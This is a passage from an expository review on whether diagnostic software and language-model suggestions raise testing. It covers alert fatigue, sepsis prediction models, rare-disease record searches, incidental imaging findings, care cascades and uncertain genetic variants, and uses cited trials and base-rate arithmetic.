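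All three conditions are common, and the tests for them are cheap and safe, so these results may not apply to a rare disease that requires a scan or a biopsy. No one carried out the health workers' plans, so the workers didn't have to deal with false positives or persuade patients to pay for tests. They also knew that a physician would see every patient next. If the patients' care had depended on these plans, the workers might have planned fewer tests or followed the advice more cautiously.

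### How many extra tests a recognized rare disease is worth

Several studies have found that suggestions from a language model help doctors recognize rare diseases. Doctors would lose this benefit if they avoided unnecessary tests by never considering those diseases.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 Chinese orthopedic physicians 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. The physicians first diagnosed the cases on their own. Later the same day, they saw a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives, and diagnosed the same cases again. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. No control group diagnosed the cases twice without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from more time to think.

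In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of a model's suggestions depends on the physician's experience. They had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each from real admission records, first alone and then with a list of ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1. Recently trained physicians and those from other specialties improved significantly, to about the level of the blood specialists, who did not improve significantly. When the model's list left out the right disease, the physicians' answers often stayed wrong or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not prevent this.

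The effect can be even larger for students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 participants, students with access to a language model put the correct disease first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

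These studies measured whether people reached the right diagnosis, not how many tests they would have ordered. The two studies of physicians also included only patients with rare diseases. Still, the results can be used to estimate how much extra testing would be acceptable. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 100,000 patients, and software raises the share of cases doctors recognize from 42% to 69%, as it did for the mid-level orthopedic physicians. Doctors would then find 27 more cases.

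If the test and treatment are like those in the earlier example, the extra tests do more good than harm as long as at least 0.4% of the people who get them have the disease. Finding 27 more cases would therefore justify up to about 7,000 extra tests, or one for every 14 patients. With the less effective treatment, whose threshold was 3.8%, the limit would be about 700 tests, or one for every 140 patients.

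The Nigerian health workers planned extra urine tests for 4% of patients and extra anemia tests for 5.4%. If suggesting a rare disease raised testing by as much, the increase would be within the limit for the better treatment but six to eight times the limit for the weaker one. A program that names several rare diseases for each patient could increase testing for each disease. The software would probably help less in a clinic than on written cases, because real patients often come in before their most telling symptoms appear, and this would lower the limits.

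This benefit is hard to measure directly in trials in ordinary care. A disease that affects 1 in 1,000 emergency patients would have occurred about once in the Swiss trial. A trial of that size can detect a large rise in CT scans but has almost no chance of showing that the scans led to the diagnosis of a particular rare disease.

### A trial that did not penalize wrong tests

In some studies, doctors say what they would do next, but the scoring hides overtesting. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a randomized trial in which 92 American physicians worked through five cases based on real patients. The cases covered treatment and testing decisions, and the physicians received new information as they went along. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those with only conventional resources such as Google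 and medical reference works. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

The graders gave credit for good answers but didn't deduct points for bad ones, so a physician who named one necessary test would score the same as a physician who named that test and three useless ones. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's advantage to 3.7 points. The score can't show whether the physicians with GPT-4 recommended more unnecessary tests.

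The researchers also had the answers rated for possible harm, and the ratings were similar in both groups. Severe harm was possible in 7.7% of the answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it. These ratings are reassuring about dangerous mistakes. They are less informative about needless blood tests, which usually do little harm to any one patient but can do a lot of harm across thousands.

### Trials in ordinary care and a tool for patients

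*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of a language model in this group. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya and included 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care after a three-year diploma. About half of the officers had a tool based on GPT-4o that read the medical record during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

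Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio favored the tool (0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. An earlier study of the tool in the same clinic network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), also found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

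The Kenyan trial's main and secondary outcomes did not include the number of tests. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which at least suggests that its advice doesn't always lead to more care. Fewer patients were also recorded as at risk of type 2 diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues think this may be because the tool identified some patients who already had the disease, which could spare them unnecessary screening.

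Expert reviewers of the Kenyan records rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better when clinicians had used the tool, but treatment failed about as often with it as without it. In Nigeria, academic physicians reviewed the records of 59 selected patients and found that the share of plans with errors was about 16 percentage points lower after the feedback. The physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement. This is a reason to be careful with studies that judge software by reviewing records, because an extra test can make a record look more thorough whether or not the patient needed it.

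Patients can also get suggestions before they see a doctor. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 1,470 adults who used the program Ada through the app of a private Portuguese health care network. Ada asks about symptoms and lists likely conditions with a probability rating for each. Before and after the users read their results, the researchers asked what kind of care they planned to seek, then checked what they did.

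| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | Actual care |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

The shift from specialists to primary care could reduce testing and the rise in emergency visits could increase it, but the study doesn't show which effect was larger. Some increase in the other groups was also inevitable, because the people who were unsure at first had to end up in one of them.

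The list of conditions may not have caused the shift. Right after reading it, slightly more people planned to see a specialist (57.3%, up from 53.0%). The fall in specialist visits came only after the app had shown them links for booking other kinds of care, such as a video call with a primary care doctor. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the links. They also had no control group and knew what participants had done in only about half of cases.

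The study rated 72% of the emergency visits as appropriate, but some of those visits could have involved unnecessary tests. Of the 95 appropriate visits, 40 counted as appropriate because they involved hospital tests, treatment or admission. Under that rule, an unnecessary visit could be rated appropriate because it included an unnecessary scan.

### Whether recommending a test matters more than naming a disease

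The results may be mixed because software increases testing mainly when it recommends tests. Isabel only names diseases, and it had little effect on testing in either study. The Nigerian tool recommended specific tests, and health workers planned more of those tests for two of the three conditions.

Such a difference could arise because, when a program only names a disease, the doctor still has to decide whether it is likely enough to investigate and which test to use. If the program also recommends a test, the doctor can skip both decisions by accepting it. Doctors may also worry more about how it would look in a lawsuit to reject a specific recommendation than to leave one disease on a long list uninvestigated.

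But the evidence for this hypothesis is weak, because the studies differ in much more than the type of suggestion. Isabel's users were mostly physicians, who may be better at dismissing irrelevant diseases than health workers with less training. Isabel also matches symptoms to descriptions of diseases, while the Nigerian tool was a language model that commented on a plan the health worker had already written. The Swiss doctors were treating real patients, while the Nigerian plans had no consequences.

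Some results point the other way. The medical students who recommended more CT scans had read the names of more diseases but had received no advice about tests. The Nigerian tool reduced malaria testing. Hautz and colleagues also describe a Belgian trial called ELMO, in which 280 family doctors treated 10,663 patients. Some of the doctors had software that suggested laboratory tests. The ELMO paper's title states that the software made test ordering more appropriate without increasing diagnostic error.

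A more likely hypothesis is that software has more influence on how many tests doctors order, in either direction, when it recommends specific tests. Strict rules for recommending a test can lead clinicians to order it less often, as seems to have happened with malaria, while loose or missing rules can lead to many more tests. A program that only names diseases leaves the doctor to decide which tests to order, so its effect depends more on how the doctor interprets the list.

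To find out whether recommending tests leads doctors to order more of them, a trial could give all the doctors the same list of diseases and add recommended tests for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Researchers could start with simulated patients, as in *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases*, where medical students and emergency residents ordered scans in an online exercise. They would need to include many patients with common diseases and record every test and what it found.

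A trial with real patients would have to be larger than the Swiss one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in CT use from 38% to 43%, researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each group. They would need more if they assigned hospitals or doctors to each version of the software, because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar tests.

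## Automatic alerts for rare conditions and alert fatigue

Doctors consult a program like Isabel when a patient puzzles them. A program that scans every medical record for a rare disease mostly checks people who don't have it, and its alerts interrupt doctors who haven't asked for help, which can lead to alert fatigue.

### How a low base rate produces false alarms

Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% scans the records of 100,000 patients for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000. Ten of the patients have the disease, and the program flags eight of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000 people, so only about 1 alert in 126 is correct.

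The same program's alerts would be much more reliable if doctors used it only for patients whose symptoms already suggested a 1% chance of the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, ten would again have the disease. The program would flag eight of them and about ten of the others, so nearly half of its alerts would be right.

An alert that is right 1 time in 126 can still be worth following up, because that 0.8% probability is above the 0.4% testing threshold from the earlier example, where treatment gave 1,000 days of healthy life. Giving all 1,008 flagged patients the blood test from that example would gain about 3,700 days in total. With the weaker treatment, testing them would lose about 2,800 days.

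But that calculation covers one disease and assumes that doctors read every alert. A program that scanned for 100 such diseases would produce about 100,000 false alarms, an average of one per patient.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Most of the evidence on ignored alerts comes from warnings about prescriptions. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of the physicians surveyed found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

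Clinicians can have a high override rate and still be paying attention to alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may be a justified response to a duplicate message or a known exception. In the 1-in-10,000 example, a doctor who dismissed every false alarm and no correct alerts would have an override rate of more than 99%. Alert fatigue is dangerous because doctors also dismiss correct alerts, and the override rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

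Comparisons between clinicians who get many alerts and those who get few are more informative. The review of drug alerts cites a study in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time, so the number of alerts may not be the whole cause. Still, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* offers a plausible explanation, which is that clinicians start to override alerts out of habit after enough false alarms.

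The form of an alert seems to matter too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software had three levels of alert for questionable prescriptions. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of them, warnings 54.2% and reminders only 1.0%. The hospital used reminders for problems it considered less serious, so prescribers may also have been reacting to how serious the problem was.

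### What has changed in the Epic sepsis model

One of the most widely used predictive alerts in medicine is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that isn't rare in hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) is one of the studies in which researchers outside the company later tested the model on their own patients.

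A common measure in these tests is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first Epic model's results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may be one reason for the poor results. Doctors usually already suspect an infection in patients who are on antibiotics, so an alert based on antibiotic use may come too late to help.

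Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 patient visits and hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7–14% with the old version.

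This is a clear improvement, but the software still produces many false alarms. The figures above count each patient once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold set off an alert, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

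The 60% detection rate also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the detection rate there to about 42%.

The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They ran the model's second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, without showing the scores to clinicians. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases but flagged 19% of patients without sepsis, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

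Neither study measured whether the alerts led to more tests or fewer deaths. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the first.

An alert for a rare disease would need to be far more specific than the new model, which had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96% at its best site. With the same accuracy, only about 1 in 670 alerts for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people would be right.

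### Searching records for rare diseases

MendelScan, a program for British general practice, shows how much sensitivity a program may have to give up to avoid false alarms. It searches the codes in patients' records for matches to a disease's diagnostic criteria. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tested its searches for 34 rare diseases on past records. The median specificity was 99.9966%, or about 34 false alarms for every million people without the disease, but the median sensitivity was only 3.8%.

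In a population of a million, a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people would have 100 patients. A search with both of these median values would flag about 4 of them, along with 34 people without the disease, so about one flag in ten would be right. The program in the first example would flag 80 of the 100 patients but also about 10,000 people without the disease. MendelScan's flags are therefore much more likely to be worth a doctor's time, but patients it doesn't flag have almost no reason to feel reassured.

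Few searches have followed patients through to a test result. One that did, *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, looked for acute hepatic porphyria, a group of inherited disorders that can cause attacks of severe abdominal pain. The researchers trained a model on 205,571 records from one medical center, which included only 30 known cases. Using the model, they found 22 patients with classic symptoms but no diagnosis and no previous test for the disease. They offered these patients a urine test through the patients' own clinicians. Seven accepted, and none had porphyria.

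Seven tests are too few to judge the model. If 10% of the flagged patients had porphyria, all seven tests would still come back negative almost half the time. A 10% yield would be excellent for a harmless urine test and a treatable disease. The study does show how few of the patients in a database end up being tested, and why a search may have to cover several hospitals before anyone can tell whether it works.

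The same kind of search can have very different consequences for different diseases. *Analysis and visualisation of electronic health records data to identify undiagnosed patients* used the records of 1.28 million patients at three hospitals in Singapore. The search found two more possible cases of Fabry disease, a rare metabolic disorder with four known cases in the data. For familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited form of very high cholesterol, it found more than 12,000 undiagnosed people who met the criteria, almost 1% of everyone in the database. A specialist can see two patients within weeks, but 12,000 could overwhelm a clinic unless someone first decided which of them to test.

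### AI readings of electrocardiograms

The best evidence that an unrequested flag can lead to more diagnoses comes from a more common condition, low ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. It is treatable but often goes undiagnosed. Doctors usually confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), tested an AI that looks for signs of low ejection fraction in an ordinary electrocardiogram. The trial randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to see the AI's results or to provide usual care. The 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and had all received an electrocardiogram during routine care. The AI flagged about 6% of them, or roughly 1,400 people.

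| Within 90 days | Teams with AI results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% |

For every 1,000 flagged patients, doctors who saw the AI's results ordered about 115 more echocardiograms and diagnosed about 50 more cases. One extra diagnosis for every two or three extra scans is a very good yield, especially since an echocardiogram is safe and painless. The overall increase in scans was small enough to be due to chance. The trial measured diagnoses rather than patients' health, so it doesn't show how much the earlier diagnoses helped.

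The AI had two advantages that an alert for a rare disease would lack. Its target condition was common, since about one in five flagged patients had it. The AI also checked only patients whose doctors had already ordered an electrocardiogram, who were presumably more likely than average to have heart trouble. Even so, about half of the flagged patients in the AI group had no echocardiogram within 90 days. Some of their doctors may have missed or dismissed the result, and others may have had good reasons to wait.

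A later trial in hospital patients had similar results. Balakumar and Chan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence may assist in early detection of decreased ejection fraction*, report that the AI led to earlier diagnosis without increasing the use of echocardiograms.

### Cancer risk prompts in general practice

Cancer is closer to the problem of rare diseases, because most patients with a possible symptom of a given cancer do not have it. The ERICA trial is testing software that uses the symptoms and blood results in British patients' records to estimate their risk of six cancers: lung, colorectal, esophageal or stomach, bladder, kidney and ovarian. The software shows the doctor a prompt when the risk of any of them reaches 2%. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), describes a plan to randomize 530 practices and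 compare how many of their patients' cancers doctors found at an early stage.

The main results are not yet out. Abel (2026) wrote in the *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog* in October that his group at the University of Exeter was still trialing the tools. The results should include referrals, the share of urgent referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis, and the number of scans and endoscopies, so they could show how many extra tests each early diagnosis required. For now, there are only smaller studies of how doctors use the prompts.

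For *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration*, Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues (2025) collected at least two weeks of data from each of 13 practices in the trial. The software produced about 6,100 alerts, but the researchers could match them to only about 1,100 consultations. Some consultations set off several alerts, and many other alerts appeared when a doctor opened a record for another task, with no patient present.

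Consultations with an alert lasted about four minutes longer than others, after adjustment for factors such as the time of day. Patients with possible cancer symptoms probably need more time anyway, so the alerts may not have caused all the difference. Half-day sessions with an alert were not clearly longer than those without one, which suggests doctors made up the time elsewhere. If each alert in the 1-in-10,000 example took four minutes, doctors would spend more than eight hours on alerts for every correct one.

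In Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, 18 doctors from the trial described the prompts as a useful defense against missing a cancer, but often redundant because some patients had already had the relevant tests, were waiting for them, or had a more likely explanation for their symptoms. One doctor pointed out that the software depends on the symptoms doctors enter as codes, and doctors tend to code a symptom when they already consider it important. Prompts may therefore appear mostly for patients whose doctors already suspect cancer, and rarely for those whose symptoms nobody recorded.

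One doctor expected to end up "not really noticing" the prompts. The interviews took place fairly soon after the doctors started using the software, so the interviews can't show whether this happened. Burns and colleagues also note that doctors get little feedback to learn from. At a 3% risk, the usual threshold for urgent referral in England, about 97 of 100 patients don't have cancer whether or not the doctor refers them.

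### How to reduce false alarms

Developers and hospitals can raise the alert threshold, add a second check, have specialists review the alerts or replace the interruption with a note in the record. All four reduce the false alarms doctors have to deal with, but they can also cause doctors to miss more cases. The table applies them to a million patients, 100 of whom have the disease from the first example. The accuracy of each remedy is assumed for illustration.

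| Method | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alert, always followed up | 80 | 20 | 10,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Higher threshold (50% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity) | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 21 |
| Original alert, then a question about symptoms | 48 | 52 | 600 | 1 in 14 |
| Original alert, then specialist review | 72 | 28 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
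| Note in the record that doctors open 20% of the time | 16 | 84 | 2,000 | 1 in 126 |

#### A higher threshold

Raising the threshold costs almost nothing to implement, and in the table it removes nine tenths of the false alarms. It also misses 30 more patients, but only if doctors would have followed up every original alert. Suppose they dismissed 87% of the original alerts, the rate at which clinicians dismiss drug interaction warnings, and were as likely to dismiss correct alerts as false ones. They would then find only about 10 of the 80 flagged cases. With the higher threshold, they would find more if they followed up more than about a fifth of the alerts. A less sensitive alert can therefore help doctors find more patients if they dismiss it less often.

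It is uncertain whether they would. The review of drug alerts describes a medical center where patients set off an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut the number by 75%, clinicians accepted the system more readily, but that doesn't show that they caught more real problems. In the physician survey described earlier, the researchers also removed about 13,000 low-priority alerts a month and saw no significant change in prescribing, which suggests that those alerts had little effect on it. A similar before-and-after comparison would be unreliable for a rare disease, because one or two extra missed cases would not be noticeable in a hospital's totals.

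#### A second check

The second check in the table is a question that 60% of patients with the disease and 6% of the others answer "yes" to, which makes it as informative as the earlier question about the spells. The two checks together leave the fewest false alarms but miss slightly more than half of the cases, and someone has to question about 10,000 people. The question helps less if the program has already used the same symptom from the record.

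The cancer prompts appear at a risk of 2%, below the 3% threshold for referral, so that doctors can ask about other symptoms and recalculate the risk before deciding whether to refer. For sepsis, Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse could provide a second check by examining the patient at the bedside.

#### Review by specialists

A specialist team can review flagged records before the patient's own doctor gets an alert. Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*. They ran MendelScan on the records of 68,705 British patients, and a doctor reviewed every flagged record. Reviewers see many alerts for the same diseases and can find out how each case ended, so they can learn from their mistakes in a way that a family doctor who gets one alert a year cannot.

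The table assumes that reviewers keep 90% of the correct alerts and reject 90% of the false ones. Review preserves more cases than the other remedies, but at ten minutes per record, 10,000 alerts would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a year's work for one person. Specialist review would be much more practical for a program like MendelScan, which flags few people. Reviewers also can't examine the patient and, like the software, can't see symptoms that nobody wrote down.

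#### A note instead of an interruption

A passive note doesn't interrupt anyone, but it doesn't make the software more accurate. If doctors open one note in five without knowing which are right, they deal with a fifth of the false alarms and find a fifth of the true cases the software flagged. The 1% success rate of reminders in the prescription study suggests that the share of notes doctors open could be much lower.

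A note works best when the doctor can wait until the next visit to investigate, as with many slowly progressing genetic diseases. It would be a poor choice for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

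## What follows a test: false positives, incidental findings and cascades

Suppose the blood test for the woman with the spells comes back positive. Her probability of having a pheochromocytoma is now about 15%, so her doctor orders a CT scan of the abdomen. The scan shows normal adrenal glands and a small mass in one kidney, unrelated to her spells. A specialist recommends a biopsy. The biopsy causes bleeding, she spends a night in the hospital, and the mass turns out to be benign.

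This is a cascade, a chain of further tests and treatments set off by one result. It began with a false positive and continued because of an incidental finding. If the mass had been a dangerous cancer, the scan might have saved her life. The scan could also have led to overdiagnosis, which Chojniak (2015) defines in *Incidentalomas* as the diagnosis of a disease that will never cause symptoms or death.

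### How false positives add up

A healthy person who has ten tests, each with a specificity of 95% and independent errors, has about a 40% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

| Number of tests | At least one false positive, if errors are independent | At least one, if errors always coincide | False positives per 100 healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 25 |
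| 10 | 40% | 5% | 50 |
| 20 | 64% | 5% | 100 |

Errors on real tests are often correlated, because one drug or a recent infection can disturb several measurements in the same blood sample. The chance of at least one false positive then usually lies between the two columns. The total number of false positives stays the same, but fewer people get them. Each of those people has several abnormal results, which a doctor can easily mistake for independent evidence of disease.

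Repeating a test is also less useful when its errors are correlated. Among the 1,000 patients with spells, the blood test gave 9 true positives and about 50 false ones. If the errors are independent, a second test leaves about eight true positives and two or three false ones, so a patient who tests positive twice has about a 77% chance of having the tumor. If half of the false positives came from a drug that the patients are still taking, about 26 false positives would remain after the second test, and the chance would be only 24%.

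*Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results* reports that 87 primary care physicians in everyday practice ordered an average of 9.9 laboratory tests per patient, and that 64% of the patients had at least one abnormal result. Some of them were ill, so not all of the abnormal results were false positives, but the physicians had considered disease unlikely in 43% of the patients. As the title indicates, physicians' expectations before a test affected how they interpreted an abnormal result. This probably prevents many cascades, since a doctor who doesn't expect disease can dismiss a slightly high value. A program that exaggerates the probability of a rare disease could make the same value look important.

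### What scans show besides the suspected disease

A blood test usually measures only what the doctor asked for, but a scan shows everything in its field of view. O’Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, combined 240 studies with about 627,000 patients:

| Scan | Patients with an incidental finding (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
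| Chest CT | 45% (36–55%) |
| CT of the colon (findings outside the colon) | 38% (21–57%) |
| Heart MRI | 34% (22–46%) |
| Spine MRI | 22% (19–26%) |
| Brain MRI | 22% (14–31%) |
| Whole-body PET or PET/CT | 2% (1–4%) |

Results varied widely between studies for most types of scan, partly because researchers count different things. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, which left out harmless abnormalities, found only about a tenth as many incidental findings on brain MRI. *Identification and management of incidental findings* counted every incidental finding in the lung cancer screening scans of 444 American veterans, mostly older men, and found a median of seven per scan.

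Most incidental findings are not cancer. In one review of chest CT that O’Sullivan and colleagues included, 28% of the findings needed further investigation and 0.6% were definitely malignant, or about 48 investigations for each cancer. The share that proves malignant depends heavily on the organ:

| Organ | Incidental findings that were malignant (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Breast | 42% (31–54%) |
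| Ovary | 28% (11–48%) |
| Thyroid | 28% (20–37%) |
| Colon | 17% (12–21%) |
| Prostate | 11% (1–28%) |
| Parotid (a salivary gland) | 5% (2–10%) |
| Adrenal gland | Almost 0% (0–0.5%) |
| Brain | Almost 0% |

These percentages also depend on which findings doctors investigate. *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* (Hui, Policeni and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,540 patients over 40 whose chest scans showed something in the breast. Radiologists recommended further breast imaging for 54 of them. Of these, 21 had the imaging, and 4 of them had cancer. That is 19% of those who had the imaging and 0.3% of everyone with a finding. The figure for the whole group could be higher, because 33 of the 54 did not have the recommended imaging.

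A benign finding can still matter. An adrenal mass found by chance is almost never malignant, but O'Sullivan and colleagues report that about 12% of patients with one had a mild excess of the hormone cortisol, and by the estimate given earlier, about 4% have a pheochromocytoma. When a test does find cancer, it may be an overdiagnosis, and doctors can't tell from one patient whether the cancer they removed was dangerous or would never have grown. Overdiagnosis can be seen only across a population, when diagnoses rise and deaths don't fall.

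The order of tests affects the number of incidental findings. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*, a study from a Saudi hospital, reports that about one scan in five showed an incidental finding and that doctors referred one in three of those patients for further evaluation. At those rates, scanning all 1,000 patients with spells would produce about 200 incidental findings and 67 referrals. Scanning only the 59 patients with a positive blood test would produce about 12 findings and 4 referrals. A scan can reveal something unrelated whether or not the patient has the suspected disease, so the harm of the scan includes the expected harm of incidental findings.

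### What doctors report about cascades

Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American internists for *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*. Almost all (99.4%) had seen a cascade after an incidental finding. More than three quarters had seen one lead to an invasive test, and about half had seen one lead to a hospital stay.

Most of the internists (87%) said that cascades had harmed their patients. They reported psychological harm most often (68%), followed by the burden of treatment (65%) and financial burden (58%). Fewer reported physical harm (16%) or a death (0.2%). The survey didn't measure how much the cascades cost.

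Cascades can also be useful. Of the same internists, 91% had seen one uncover something important and treatable, and 59% had seen one uncover a cancer. But useless cascades seem to be more frequent, since 31% of the internists saw one at least monthly, while 15% saw a useful one that often. Among the most recent cascades the internists described, even those with an important result had harmed the patient or the physician in 82% of cases, compared with 87% for those without one.

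When asked why they had investigated that finding, 59% of the doctors said it had seemed clinically important, 44% mentioned the norms of their practice or community, and 31% had worried about a lawsuit. More than half knew of no guideline for the situation. A program that names rare diseases could make this problem worse, because doctors are even less likely to have guidelines for following up borderline results on tests they rarely order.

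Fewer than half of the eligible physicians responded to the survey, and people may remember dramatic cascades better than routine ones. The survey also can't show what share of tests leads to a cascade. *Association of Low Value Testing With Subsequent Health Care Use* (2020) used health records from low-risk patients who had an annual checkup. Those who received low-value tests were more likely to have specialist visits, further tests and procedures afterward. Doctors may have tested the patients they were more worried about, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

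### Uncertain results in genetic tests

About 80% of rare diseases are often said to be genetic, so a suggestion from diagnostic software may lead to a genetic test.

 The laboratory may then find a variant of uncertain significance, a difference in a gene that it can't classify as either harmful or harmless.

*The landscape of reported VUS in multi-gene panel and genomic testing* (Rehm, Alaimo and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 1.5 million results from 19 North American laboratories. Of the tests that covered a chosen panel of genes, 32.6% found an uncertain variant and no cause for the disease, while 10.3% found a cause. The rate of uncertain results was 6% for panels of 2 to 10 genes and 76% for panels of more than 200.

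Uncertain results accumulate as more genes are tested, much as false positives do with more tests. If a panel of six genes has a 6% chance of an uncertain result and each gene's result is independent, a panel of 200 genes would have about an 87% chance, not far from the observed 76%. But tests that read all of a patient's genes, or the whole genome, had a lower rate (22.5%) than the panels. Laboratories report only some of the uncertain variants from these broad tests, after considering the patient's symptoms and often the parents' genes. With samples from both parents, the rate was 18.9%, compared with 27.6% without them.

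An uncertain variant can lead to treatment that the patient doesn't need. Rehm and colleagues cite a study in which people without cancer had surgery more often if they had an uncertain variant, although laboratories later reclassified many such variants as benign. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, reports that 75–95% of reclassified variants move toward benign.

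The statement still recommends reporting uncertain variants to most patients with symptoms, if the variants are relevant to those symptoms. Many harmful variants occur in only one family, so the laboratory may never learn what a variant does unless it reports the variant and relatives get tested too. The statement generally advises against reporting uncertain variants to people without symptoms or a family history. It also supports dividing uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups, because the probability that one causes disease can range from 10% to 90%.

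Reporting also creates a duty to follow up. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) reviewed the records of 5,158 genetics patients and found 26 cases in which a laboratory had updated its classification in a public database but nobody had told the patient.

Software could reduce the number of uncertain results by suggesting specific diseases. If a program suggests Fabry disease, the doctor can order a test of one gene and an enzyme test that helps show whether a variant in that gene is harmful. A list of many vaguely related diseases may lead the doctor to order a panel of 200 genes instead.

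### When AI looks for diseases nobody asked about

AI can also examine a scan for diseases unrelated to the reason a doctor ordered it. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes Percival, a model that can run in the background and look for signs of many conditions. The patient needs no extra scan at first, but may need one to check what the AI finds.

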